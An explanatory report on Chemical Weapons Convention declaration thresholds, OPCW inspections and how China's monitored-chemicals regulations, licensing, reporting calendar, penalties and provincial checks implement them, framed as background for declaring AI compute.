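# China's chemical industry declarations and OPCW inspections, and what they suggest about declaring AI compute

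## What must a country tell the OPCW about its chemical industry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a disarmament treaty in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to report on the parts of their civilian chemical industry that could help make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives these reports, known as declarations, and sends inspectors to check some of them. More than 190 states are members, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance page *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. China declares more industrial sites than any other member. How its government collects this information from chemical plants also bears on whether it could make companies that run AI data centres declare their computing capacity.

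### Why a weapons treaty reaches ordinary factories

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* commits each member of the treaty never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It counts a toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine.

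A chemical's name often says little about whether it is meant for weapons. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and textile dyes, and it is also one reaction away from mustard gas. Phosphorus trichloride is used to make pesticides and can be used to make nerve agents. A flat ban on such chemicals would have shut down a good deal of legitimate manufacturing, while a ban that ignored them would have let a government openly stockpile weapons ingredients by claiming they were for dye. The worry, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention puts it in *Verification*, is weapons production "in the guise of chemical manufacturing for peaceful purposes". Article VI of the Convention is a compromise that keeps the chemicals legal but requires states to report on them and let inspectors in.

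### Three lists and a very wide net

Most of the reporting depends on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. In guidance for companies expecting an inspection, the UK government (2016) describes them as a rough ranking by commercial use and by relevance to chemical warfare.

Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons agents and their closest precursors, which have few uses other than weapons, though one of the nitrogen mustards on the list, chlormethine, is also a cancer drug. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts and at facilities that they declare in detail. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial use but would still be dangerous if misused, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. It includes triethanolamine, an ingredient of many face creams and shampoos, because a chemist can turn it into another nitrogen mustard.

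Countries must also declare some plants that make no listed chemicals. A site that produces enough discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) is an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a DOC as any compound of carbon, other than its oxides, its sulphides and metal carbonates, that can be identified by chemical name, by structural formula if known, and by registry number if it has one. This definition covers most organic chemicals. The active ingredient of aspirin is a DOC, for example, and a factory that makes several hundred tonnes of it a year is an OCPF. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt, according to *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), a paper for an OPCW seminar in Beijing.

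The rules cover plants that make chemicals like aspirin mainly because of their equipment. The UK guidance gives the plants' versatility as the reason, since reactors and pipework that make a drug this year could make something else next year. The declaration threshold is lower for DOCs that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine (PSF chemicals), because some of them are starting materials for chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. The weedkiller glyphosate, which contains phosphorus, is a familiar PSF chemical.

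### How much is enough to count

Each class of chemicals has a yearly quantity above which the state must declare a plant site. Most classes also have a higher threshold, above which the site is open to routine inspection. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) repeats the treaty's definition of a plant site as one or more plants at one location under one operational control, together with shared facilities such as laboratories and warehouses.

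| Class | State must declare the site above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | No tonnage threshold: permitted production facilities, small laboratory amounts aside | The same facilities |
| Schedule 2A, starred entry (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other entries | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes in total |
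| DOCs | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |
| PSF chemicals | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold, according to UK government guidance for companies (2025). The Schedule 3 thresholds come from Part VIII of the Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's detailed rules. The 200-tonne inspection threshold applies to a site's combined Schedule 3 chemicals, counting only those that individually exceed 30 tonnes. For DOCs, the two thresholds are usually the same, so a site that must be declared is also open to inspection. The exception is a site that is declared only for its PSF output and makes less than 200 tonnes.

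Whether a site must be declared depends on what it does with a chemical as well as the amount. A Schedule 2 site counts if it produces, processes or consumes the chemical, so a textile works that consumes enough thiodiglycol must be declared. Schedule 3 covers only production, so a cosmetics factory can buy triethanolamine in bulk without having to be declared. A Schedule 2 site also stays declarable if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years, whereas for Schedule 3 only the past year and the coming one matter.

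Some counting rules are more generous than the table suggests. States need not declare mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. For Schedule 2A chemicals, the general cut-off is 1 per cent, with some exemptions for small quantities in mixtures of up to 10 per cent. Above the cut-off, only the chemical itself counts, so 100 tonnes of a mixture with 40 per cent triethanolamine is declared as 40 tonnes. The PSF threshold applies to each chemical separately. A site that makes 25 tonnes each of five PSF chemicals and no other DOCs therefore has nothing to declare, because no single chemical reaches 30 tonnes and the total of 125 tonnes is below 200.

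### What goes into the declaration

A country that joins the Convention must file an initial declaration within 30 days. Among other things, the declaration must name any site that has made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons since 1 January 1946. After that, the country must file declarations every year, and this annual duty has two layers.

One declaration gives national totals. For each Schedule 2 chemical, the state reports how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for each Schedule 3 chemical, how much it produced, imported and exported. It breaks the trade figures down by partner country but names no companies. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, can check the trade figures without visiting anyone by comparing what one state says it exported with what the other says it imported. The figures often disagree. Tanzman and Kellman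 warned in 2000 that if many states filed late or inaccurate trade data, evidence of real violations could be "lost in the noise", and more than twenty years later the OPCW still described mismatched trade figures as a major and long-standing problem. A mismatch is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the causes the OPCW lists include poorly informed customs officers, confusion over units, and cargo that leaves one country in December and arrives in another in January.

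The other layer is the list of plant sites, which gives less detail for more ordinary chemicals. For a Schedule 2 site, the state declares the quantities, the production capacity of each plant that makes the chemical, and what the plant does with it. For a Schedule 3 site, it declares the purpose of production and a tonnage range instead of an exact figure. For an OCPF, it declares only the name, location, main activities and approximate production range.

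### The yearly calendar

For 2026, each state had to tell the OPCW by early November 2025, at least 60 days before the year began, which Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 activities it expected at its plant sites. By the end of March 2027, within 90 days of the year's end, it must report the activities that took place. Schedule 1 facilities follow the same pattern, except that the forecast is due 90 days before the year begins. For OCPFs, states report only on the past year.

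Plans can change after a state submits its forecast. The UK government (2025) acknowledges to its Schedule 3 producers that forecasting a year ahead "may be an extremely difficult task", and the Convention provides for this with a declaration of additionally planned activities. If a producer decides in June to start making a chemical that was not in the forecast, the state must tell the OPCW at least five days before production starts. Any increase over the forecast quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical requires a new declaration, while an increase for a Schedule 3 chemical requires one only if it moves the plant into a higher production range or over a threshold. States must report these expansions but may choose whether to report that a site has stopped. If a state finds an error in an old declaration, or an inspection reveals one, the state sends a replacement page.

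Because the OCPF report covers only past activity, the OPCW begins each year with an old list. BIS therefore asks American DOC plants that will not exceed 200 tonnes in 2026 to say so by 14 December, so that inspectors do not visit them in the first three months of 2027 based on outdated figures.

### Who collects the information

The Convention places duties on states, not on chemical companies. Each state has to turn its obligations into domestic law, including criminal law against the banned activities. It must also name a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. China's is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In India, for example, the implementing Act (as hosted by Indian Kanoon) has the National Authority collect data from industry, check declarations and coordinate inspections. India's National Authority also sends escorts with the inspectors to clear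 up ambiguities and protect the plant's confidential information.

Each state largely decides for itself how to collect the data it declares. The guidelines for national totals on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals cover how states should report the data and expressly leave collection to them. The quality of a declaration therefore depends heavily on domestic law. A National Authority without the legal power to demand figures from traders or factories will send the OPCW an incomplete declaration, and the OPCW names this weakness as one source of mismatches in declared trade.

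### Routine and challenge inspections

The OPCW routinely inspects only sites that a state has declared and that are above the inspection threshold. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Routine inspections would not cover a secret factory, because the OPCW chooses sites from lists that governments supply.

The Convention provides for challenge inspections to deal with secret factories. Any member may request one at any facility or location, declared or not, on another member's territory. The requesting state must explain the basis for its suspicion. The Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, then gives the suspected state as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The suspected state cannot veto the inspection. The 41-member Executive Council can stop it, but only if three-quarters of all its members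 (31) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in that decision. The inspected state may still shield sensitive installations and information unrelated to the Convention, and it can negotiate how much the team sees.

On paper this is an unusually strong power, but as far as is publicly known, no member has ever used it, so nobody knows how a large state would respond to an inspection team arriving with half a day's warning. Tanzman and Kellman suggest that good declarations might make such an inspection unnecessary, because a state under suspicion could point to years of verified declarations and settle the matter by consultation. Gaps in those declarations, they add, might provoke the request the state wants to avoid. That is plausible, but their example is hypothetical.

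### A plant that makes 150 tonnes

A factory that makes 150 tonnes of triethanolamine a year for cosmetics companies, and nothing else that the Convention covers, is well past the 30-tonne threshold, so its government must declare it. The government includes the site in the forecast each November and in the report on the past year each March, giving its name, its location, the purpose of production and the range into which its output falls.

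Inspectors will not make a routine visit, because 150 tonnes is below the 200-tonne threshold. The OPCW knows that the plant exists and roughly how much it makes, but it relies on the company, and on whatever checks the National Authority carries out, for the figure itself. If the plant actually made 250 tonnes, the false figure would also exempt it from routine inspection.

Small changes in production could open the factory to routine inspection. If it adds 60 tonnes of a second Schedule 3 chemical, its total rises to 210 tonnes, the site becomes open to routine inspection, and the government must tell the OPCW at least five days before the new production starts. If it instead adds two Schedule 3 chemicals at 28 tonnes each, it makes 206 tonnes in all but stays closed to routine inspection, because a chemical counts toward the total only if the site makes more than 30 tonnes of it. A new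 line making 250 tonnes of aspirin would also open the site to routine inspection, as an OCPF. Otherwise, OPCW inspectors could enter the factory against its government's wishes only if another member requested a challenge inspection.

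## What does Chinese law require of a chemical plant?

China applies the Convention to its factories through regulations from the State Council (the country's cabinet), a list of chemicals, and detailed rules from the ministry in charge. Together, these go further than the treaty by requiring many plants to get permission before they build or start up a production line.

### The rules and their dates

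The main text is the State Council's *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995), issued on 27 December 1995, sixteen months before the Convention entered into force. China's Foreign Ministry calls them "Regulations" in English. Their legal term for all the chemicals they cover is "monitored chemicals", which some translators render as "controlled chemicals". The State Council amended the Regulations on 8 January 2011, in a decision that revised a batch of older regulations. The visible change in the amended version, the State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Monitored Chemicals* (1995), is that Article 25 now refers to a newer public-order law, while the fines remain at their 1995 levels.

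The Regulations describe the chemicals only in general terms, and a separate list names them. The Ministry of Chemical Industry published the first list on 15 May 1996, according to ChemRadar (2024), a chemical compliance service. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), now responsible for the list, issued the current version on 3 June 2020, according to ChemRadar's *List of Various Chemicals Subject to Supervision and Control* (2020). MIIT proposed this revision to add four groups of chemicals and match an amendment to the Convention's lists that took effect on 7 June 2020, according to ChemLinked's *China Consults on the Revision to the List of Monitored Chemicals*.

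Most of what a plant manager needs to know is in the detailed rules. The first version was the Ministry of Chemical Industry's *Detailed Rules for the Implementation of the Regulations on Monitored Chemicals* (1997). In March 2018 MIIT (2018) gave the public a month to comment on a replacement, and that July it issued the final *Detailed Rules for the Implementation of the Regulations on Monitored Chemicals* (2018), known as Order 48. Order 48 took effect on 1 January 2019 and repealed the 1997 rules.

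None of these texts appears to have a later revision. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Non-proliferation and Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2025), updated on 29 August 2025, still gives 2011 as the latest date for the Regulations, 2020 for the chemical list and 2018 for the detailed rules. In February 2025 MIIT added trial working standards for data reporting, summarised in ChemRadar's *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025), but these deal with procedure.

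The *Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2025) is a newer law with a similar name, but it belongs to a different system. It took effect on 1 May 2026, covers toxic, corrosive, explosive or flammable chemicals, and mainly aims to prevent accidents. A plant may have to comply with both systems.

### Four categories

The first three categories of monitored chemicals follow the Convention's three schedules. The Regulations define Category 1 as chemicals that can serve as weapons, Category 2 as precursors, and Category 3 as main raw materials for making weapons. Category 4 covers "specific organic chemicals" other than explosives and pure hydrocarbons, and corresponds to the Convention's discrete organic chemicals. Within Category 4, Chinese law treats PSF chemicals (those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) much more strictly than the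 rest.

| Category | Example | What a producer needs first | Regular reports | Keep production records for at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chlormethine, the cancer drug | MIIT approval, and a small facility that MIIT has designated | Direct to MIIT | No period given |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Construction approval and a special production licence | Forecast and past year | 3 years |
| 3 | Triethanolamine | Construction approval and a special production licence | Forecast and past year | 1 year |
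| 4, PSF chemicals | Glyphosate | Construction approval and a special production licence | Past year | 1 year |
| 4, all others | Aspirin | A filing with the province | Past year | 1 year |

Chinese law allows the production of Category 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, drug manufacture or protection against chemical weapons. A hospital or laboratory that wants to use one must apply to MIIT, buy from a producer that MIIT has designated, and send MIIT a copy of the contract.

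Category 2 is the only category in which ordinary commercial buyers also need a licence. A textile works that uses thiodiglycol in its dyes must hold a use licence, and the dealer who sells it the chemical must hold a trading licence. Under Order 48, buyer and seller must check each other's licences and keep copies. Dealers also send the province their sales records every January and July. If everyone complies, officials can trace a chemical from its producer to its final user.

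Only firms that the Chinese government has designated may import or export chemicals in the first three categories, so other manufacturers must trade through one of them. The designated firms report their yearly figures directly to MIIT and keep their records for at least three years. To export, they also need a written guarantee from the importing country's government, or a body it has authorised, that the goods will not be used in weapons or passed on to a third country. Limiting trade to designated firms should help with the problem of mismatched trade figures, since MIIT chooses the firms that supply its data and can drop them.

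### From building site to licence

A company that wants to make glyphosate needs government approval three times before it can sell any.

A chemical plant must first apply to its province's industry department for permission to build. The department has 20 working days to review the application and pass it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which has another 20 to decide. Expanding or converting an existing plant requires the same procedure.

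Once the plant is finished, the company has 40 working days to ask for a completion check. The province carries out the check and MIIT must approve the result. A plant fails if its rated capacity is at least 150 per cent of the capacity in its design, or if the company seriously misled officials. Order 48 does not explain the capacity test, but the test would catch a company that got approval for a small plant and built a much larger one. A company that fails has six months to fix the problem and apply again.

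Only then can the company apply for the special production licence. It must show that it has the money, premises, equipment and qualified staff, that it meets local environmental and safety requirements, and that it can carry out its duties under the Convention. It must also have no record of illegally making, trading or using monitored chemicals in the past five years. The province sends experts to assess the plant on site, and MIIT decides. The licence lasts five years, and the company must apply to renew it six months before it expires.

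Neither the Regulations nor Order 48 sets a minimum tonnage for this licence. Under the rules as written, a plant making five tonnes of glyphosate a year needs one, although the Convention does not require China to declare such a plant unless it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

The licence gives the government strong leverage over these companies, because a company that loses it can no longer legally make its product. The government has most of that leverage when it first issues the licence and at each five-year renewal. The 1997 rules also let officials withdraw a licence between renewals if a company failed a spot check or broke the production and sales rules. Order 48 contains no such provision, although more general Chinese laws on administrative licences may still allow it. The five-year condition mentions illegal production, trade and use but not false data, so it is unclear whether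 misreporting alone would block a renewal. An official could probably argue that a company with a history of false reports is unable to carry out the Convention's duties.

### Plants that only have to file

Because aspirin contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, Article 8 of the Regulations requires a company that wants to make it only to file with the provincial department before production starts. Under these rules, the company doesn't need construction approval, an expert visit or a special licence that it would have to renew.

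The government can still demand data from a company that needs no licence and fine it for hiding any, but it cannot use its strongest leverage over chemical companies, the threat of taking away their licence. If the owner of an aspirin factory never files a declaration, the province will not learn of the factory from a licence application. Officials would have to find out some other way, for example from business registrations, safety permits or a local inspection.

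The penalty for not filing is also unclear. Order 48 sets a fine for building a plant without approval, but only for plants that need approval. Article 21 of the Regulations punishes anyone who makes monitored chemicals "in violation of" them, which could cover a company that failed to file. But Order 48 applies Article 21 only to unapproved production of chemicals in the first three categories and PSF chemicals, and to production on an expired licence.

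### The duty to report

Article 5 of the Regulations requires anyone who makes, trades or uses monitored chemicals to report data on the chemicals and their intended use to the authorities, and to accept the authorities' supervision. Users of chemicals in the first two categories must also regularly report how much they consumed and how much final product they made with them.

Articles 34 to 40 of Order 48 set out a routine for meeting this duty. Companies that make, use, import or export monitored chemicals fill in a standard form, the National Monitored Chemicals Statistical Report, through a data system that MIIT runs. Article 34 expressly requires companies to fill in this form to help the authorities complete China's declaration under the Convention.

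Companies report through their province, except for Category 1 producers and users and the designated trading firms, which deal directly with MIIT. The province checks the figures and adds them up before sending them on. Each plant must report in the province where it is located, so a company with plants in several provinces cannot send one combined report from its head office. According to the 1997 version of this rule, the purpose is to avoid leaving plants out or counting them twice.

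Companies that make Category 2 or 3 chemicals, or use Category 2 chemicals, must report what they did in the past year and what they expect to do in the next. Category 4 producers report only on the past year. These annual reports follow the Convention's calendar. A plant that expects to exceed its forecast must report the change at least 20 working days before the extra activity begins. The Convention requires the state to notify the OPCW only five days ahead, so Chinese officials have about three weeks to process the change.

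Article 40 forbids companies from refusing to report, submitting false figures, or omitting or concealing anything. In return, officials who handle the data must protect the companies' commercial and technical secrets.

### How long to keep the records

Order 48 requires plants to keep production and use records for at least three years for Category 2 chemicals and at least one year for Categories 3 and 4. Inspectors need these records to check the figures a plant reports. The three-year minimum fits the Convention's practice of looking back three years at Schedule 2 sites.

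The one-year minimum for keeping records may be too short. Order 48 does not state when the year starts. If it starts on the date of each record, a triethanolamine plant could legally throw away its January 2025 production log in January 2026, about two months before China's declaration for 2025 was due in The Hague. An inspector who came that summer would have to rely on whatever the plant had chosen to keep. The 1997 rules set no minimum period, but they required an inspected plant to show Chinese officials its annual output for the previous three years and its daily production records.

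A company that stops production must hand its production records to the local authorities. If it made chemicals in Category 2 or 3, or traded or used Category 2 chemicals, it must also send the province a plan for disposing of its equipment, stock and data.

### The duty to let inspectors in

Chinese officials may inspect any company that makes, trades, uses, imports or exports monitored chemicals. Under the 1997 rules, they could compare the plant's activities and quantities with its reports, follow the production line from the raw material store to the waste treatment area, and take samples. They could not inspect the company's finances, prices, personnel files, research or patents. Order 48 has no such list and simply requires companies to cooperate and not withhold information. MIIT's draft of the revised rules included random spot checks and a list of things to verify, but the final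 version left both out. Random checks have continued, however. The Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology's 2025 inspection plan provides for them and cites the Regulations and the detailed rules as its authority.

Article 42 of Order 48 also requires companies to accept OPCW inspectors if they produce monitored chemicals, or use Category 2 chemicals, in quantities that reach the Convention's inspection threshold. The company must provide the data the inspectors need, answer their questions promptly, show them the areas covered by their mandate, and cooperate when they take and analyse samples. It must also give them a place to work and a means of communication. The local authorities must help with transport, security and health arrangements.

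A Chinese company therefore cannot refuse an OPCW inspection on the ground that only the state signed the treaty. Article 42 is less clear about challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Order 48 defines international inspections as "including initial and routine inspections" and ends the list with a word meaning "and so on", so the definition may cover challenge inspections. But Article 42 places the duty on companies whose quantities reach the threshold, and a secret plant might not have reported any quantities. The 1997 rules were broader. They opened the sites on their domestic inspection list to international teams, and that list included places suspected of breaking the Regulations.

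### Private and foreign companies

These duties apply regardless of who owns the plant. The Regulations cover all production, trade and use of monitored chemicals within China, and Article 7 forbids "any unit or individual" from making the licensed chemicals without permission. Article 2 of the 1997 rules explicitly included wholly foreign-owned companies, Chinese-foreign joint ventures and individual businesses among those that had to comply.

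Order 48 applies to anyone who carries out the regulated activities in China. It no longer lists types of owner, but it covers the same companies. A licence applicant must be a legal person or an unincorporated organisation, which appears to rule out an individual who wants to make PSF chemicals in his own name. This requirement does not distinguish between state-owned, private Chinese and foreign companies. On paper, a German company's plant in China must fill in the same forms and admit the same inspectors as a state-owned plant.

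### What a violation can cost

The largest fines are in the Regulations. Order 48 adds smaller ones for specific offences.

| Offence | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal production | Up to 200,000 yuan if not corrected by a deadline; in serious cases, an order to stop production | Regulations, Article 21 |
| Illegal use | Up to 50,000 yuan if not corrected by a deadline | Regulations, Article 22 |
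| Illegal trade | Loss of the goods and illegal income, and a possible fine of one to two times the illegal turnover | Regulations, Article 23 |
| Hiding or refusing to report data, or obstructing Chinese inspectors | Up to 50,000 yuan | Regulations, Article 24 |
| Building without the required approval | Order to stop work and dismantle the facility, and a possible fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan | Order 48, Article 47 |
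| Altering, selling or lending a licence | Up to 30,000 yuan | Order 48, Article 48 |
| Buying or selling Category 2 chemicals without the right licences, or failing to keep records | Warning and up to 30,000 yuan | Order 48, Article 50 |
| Getting import or export approval with false papers | Warning, a possible fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, and no new applications until the company puts things right | Order 48, Article 52 |
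| Refusing or obstructing an international inspection | Warning and up to 30,000 yuan | Order 48, Article 54 |

These fines are small for an industrial company. The maximum for hiding data is 50,000 yuan (roughly US$7,000), which is unlikely to deter a chemical manufacturer with a serious reason to hide something. The maximum fine is also lower for obstructing OPCW inspectors than for obstructing Chinese officials, even though obstructing the inspectors could put China in breach of a treaty.

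MIIT has made the rules on reporting stricter in some ways. Under the 1997 rules, a company that deliberately omitted or misreported data first got a warning and a deadline, and officials could fine it only if it missed the deadline. Order 48 drops the requirement that the omission be deliberate and refers directly to Article 24 of the Regulations, which allows an immediate fine. But MIIT has lowered the maximum fine for building without approval. The 1997 rules allowed fines of up to 200,000 yuan if the company failed to correct the violation, while the maximum is now 30,000 yuan.

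For a company that needs a licence, an order to dismantle a plant or stop production would cost far more than a fine. The authorities also publicise the penalties they impose, and Article 25 of the Regulations provides for prosecution if a violation amounts to a crime. But if an aspirin factory files properly and then hides part of its output, the penalty that clearly applies, short of prosecution, is a fine of up to 50,000 yuan.

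## How does a plant's report reach The Hague?

A Chinese chemical plant's figures pass through its city, its province and a ministry office in Beijing before China sends them to the OPCW. Officials check the figures at each level, mostly by comparing them with information they already have.

### The offices and who pays for them

In 1994, well before the Convention took effect, the State Council's General Office circulated proposals from the Ministry of Chemical Industry on how to prepare China's chemical industry for it. Under the 1997 rules, that ministry managed monitored chemicals nationally and the provincial chemical departments managed them locally. Offices for Convention affairs at each level carried out the rules.

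The chemical ministry no longer exists, and MIIT has taken over its role. MIIT's National CWC Implementation Office (the "national office" below) runs the yearly reporting and compiles China's declaration.

Questions that concern several ministries go to an inter-ministerial joint meeting of 17 government bodies, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). The joint meeting proposes changes to the law, coordinates the reception of OPCW inspectors and guides the management of monitored chemicals across the country. At its seventh plenary on 21 May 2025, it called for closer coordination between ministries and provinces, according to GMT8 Press' *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). It also called for a revision of the "Regulations on the Management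 of Chemicals", which is probably the English report's name for the 1995 Regulations on monitored chemicals. A revision could raise the fines.

Every province with relevant industry has an office for this work, and areas with a lot of chemical industry also have city and county offices. Each office is usually part of the local industry department, but Order 48 lets a local government give the job to another department.

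Under Article 4 of Order 48, each level of government pays for its own officials' work on the Convention, so a county with many chemical plants has to fund the checks on them unless a higher level chooses to help. Companies pay for their own reporting staff and for the workspace and communications that international inspectors need, and Order 48 has no provision for reimbursing them.

Hong Kong and Macao collect data under their own laws and submit their declarations through the central government. *Anticipated Activities Involving Scheduled Chemicals in 2027*, a circular from Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department dated 15 July 2026, gave companies until 28 July to report their plans for 2027.

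### Working out which chemicals count

A company must first work out which of its chemicals the law covers. For the first three categories, it can look them up in MIIT's list. It must use the chemical name, since a trade name or brand would not match, and it must include chemicals it makes only as a step towards something else. MIIT can exempt mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical.

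A plant may have to report a chemical even if it is an unwanted by-product. MIIT's trial work standards of February 2025 give the example of perfluoroisobutene, a highly toxic Category 2 chemical that forms during the production of hexafluoropropylene, a raw material for fluoropolymers. Plants usually treat it on site and burn it, and they have to explain this in their report.

Discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) are harder because the Convention does not list them. In a position paper for a conference reviewing the Convention, China (2023) said chemical companies commonly have difficulty identifying DOCs correctly. A company also has to decide whether each DOC contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, how much of it to count, and which product group code describes it. These codes are three-digit numbers from an appendix to the OPCW's Declarations Handbook that indicate roughly what kind of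 product a site makes.

Many chemicals could fit several codes, but a company may choose only one for each DOC. MIIT's standards therefore rank the codes. For pesticides, medicines, dyes, cosmetics and other products with a specific use, the company chooses the code based on the product's use in the market. For general-purpose chemicals, it chooses based on chemical structure. The standards also list codes that a DOC can never have.

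Tonnage is easy to miscount. If a plant purifies a DOC in several stages, it counts only the final product, since counting every stage would count the same material more than once. If a plant makes 100 tonnes of an intermediate DOC, uses 60 tonnes itself and sells 40, it reports 40. If it instead sends the 60 tonnes to another plant on the same site, it reports all 100.

To address the identification problem, China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 DOCs in 2018. Each entry gives the chemical's name, registry number, formula, structure, main use and product group code, and whether it is a PSF chemical. China's National Authority checked the catalogue with the OPCW's Technical Secretariat and released it as a free download in 2019. The work built on earlier research. In 2015 the authorities asked the China National Chemical Information Center to study product codes for Category 4 chemicals,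 according to the chapter *Ⅱ Submission of National Declarations to OPCW* in China's implementation report for that year.

A manager who finds a product in the catalogue no longer has to work out its code or whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Because of the joint check, OPCW inspectors should also accept the catalogue's answers. But no catalogue can include every DOC, and a company whose product is missing still has to apply the definition. China reports that the catalogue was popular but gives no figures on whether errors fell after 2019.

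The Convention's member states still often make errors in their declarations. Citing the Secretariat's inspection findings, China lists the most common ones: a plant's main activities, its production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals, the product group codes of DOCs, and the approximate number of plants making DOCs or PSF chemicals. An appendix to MIIT's 2025 standards covers all of these. Under it, for example, a company making the weedkiller glufosinate should use the code for the weedkiller, even if it makes two Category 2 chemicals in the process. For capacity, a plant that has started production should normally report the highest output it achieved in trial runs, not the figure in the designer's plans.

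### From the plant to Beijing

Companies have filed online since 2015, when China moved to a new version of the OPCW's declaration software to prepare its forecasts for 2016. They now use a system that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the "OPCW data collection and declaration system". To join, a new company gets a code from its province and registers an account, which the national office then activates. The code has two digits for the province, a letter for the city and a four-digit serial number.

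The company must appoint someone who knows some chemistry to fill in the forms. Its legal representative or a representative of the facility must check them. After filing online, the company exports the forms, stamps them with its official seal and sends them to the province.

The trial standards, in force since 19 February 2025, set a timetable for two rounds of reporting. The table applies this timetable to 2026 activities, assuming the national office sends each notice on the last permitted day.

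| Step | Time allowed | Forecast for 2026 | Report on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National office sends notice | By 15 June or 30 November | 15 June 2025 | 30 November 2026 |
| Province passes it to the cities | 10 working days after the notice | Late June 2025 | Mid-December 2026 |
| Company files its data | 35 working days after the notice | About 1 August 2025 | About 19 January 2027 |
| Province reports to the national office | 50 working days after the notice | Late August 2025 | Mid-February 2027 |
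| China submits its declaration | The Convention's deadline | Early November 2025 | End of March 2027 |

Every working-day deadline runs from the date of the national notice. If a province takes its full ten days, its companies have at most 25 left, and fewer if the city is slow to pass the notice on. Companies have even less time for the report on the past year, because they cannot know their December output until the month ends. They then have less than three weeks to complete the year's figures.

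A company has to forecast by about 1 August 2025 how much it will make in December 2026, sixteen months later. Under the standards, it should consider market demand, maintenance and production plans. This early deadline gives the Chinese government extra time to submit the forecasts. According to the 2015 and 2016 implementation reports, China submitted them in September in both years, although those for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals were not due until November.

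### What officials check

City officials first review the reports and add up the figures. If they see a need, they can have county officials or the managers of a chemical industrial park verify the figures on site.

The province does most of the checking. It must have dedicated reviewers, who focus on capacity, output, main activities, product codes and the number of plants. They compare a company's figures with its reports from other years, with reports from companies that make similar products, and with its permits for construction, production, trade or use. They should notice if a plant reports more output than its approved capacity or suddenly reports half of last year's output. The province sends the national office the figures and a list of plant sites that have closed for good or dismantled their equipment.

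These comparisons are good at catching typing errors, wrong codes and sudden changes. They are less likely to catch a company that has understated its output by a similar amount every year, because its reports agree with one another. The permit check is also of little use for products like aspirin, which need no production licence. Visiting the site and checking sales records or raw material purchases would be more likely to expose this kind of understatement.

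The national office then reviews the report itself. If it finds an error or has a question, it returns the report, and the province must make sure the company corrects it within three working days. Once the figures are final, the office compiles the national declaration, gets it approved and submits it to the OPCW through diplomatic channels.

China may need to correct a declaration after submitting it because a domestic inspection finds an error, the OPCW asks about a figure, or an OPCW inspection report calls for a change. In each case, the province must get the company's correction to the national office within 10 working days, or sooner if the office sets an urgent deadline. China then sends the OPCW a correction or a supplement.

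### A pesticide maker's year

Suppose a private company makes phosphorus trichloride, a Category 3 chemical, and turns all of it into pesticides on the same site. In July 2025 it uses the online system to forecast that it will make 900 tonnes in 2026. It also enters the name and code of the plant that makes the chemical, which should both stay the same from year to year. The name should match the one OPCW inspectors would hear in a site briefing.

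The company also chooses a code to report why it makes the chemical. It stores the phosphorus trichloride in permanent tanks before using it, so it chooses the code for an intermediate stored and used on site. It would need a different code if it piped the chemical straight to the next plant without separating or storing it, and a third code if it sold the chemical to another company.

The plant records its production from January 2026. In June, pesticide orders rise, and the managers expect to make 1,200 tonnes over the year instead of the planned 900. Their existing equipment can produce that much, so they need no new construction approval. They expect to pass 900 tonnes on 1 September.

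Order 48 requires 20 working days' notice, so the company must report the change by 4 August. The province and the national office then have until 27 August, five days before the extra production starts, to pass the report on to the OPCW. China has to notify the OPCW because the new total crosses 1,000 tonnes, the boundary between two of the Convention's production ranges. If the company had raised its plan only to 950 tonnes, Order 48 as written would still require it to tell the Chinese authorities, but China would not have to tell the OPCW.

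On 30 November the national office sends its notice for the report on 2026. By the end of December the company has made 1,225 tonnes of product that was 98 per cent phosphorus trichloride that year. The system multiplies the two figures and records about 1,200 tonnes of the pure chemical. The company's legal representative checks the report, and the company files it by 19 January 2027. If any of its pesticides are DOCs, it reports those too, as Category 4 chemicals.

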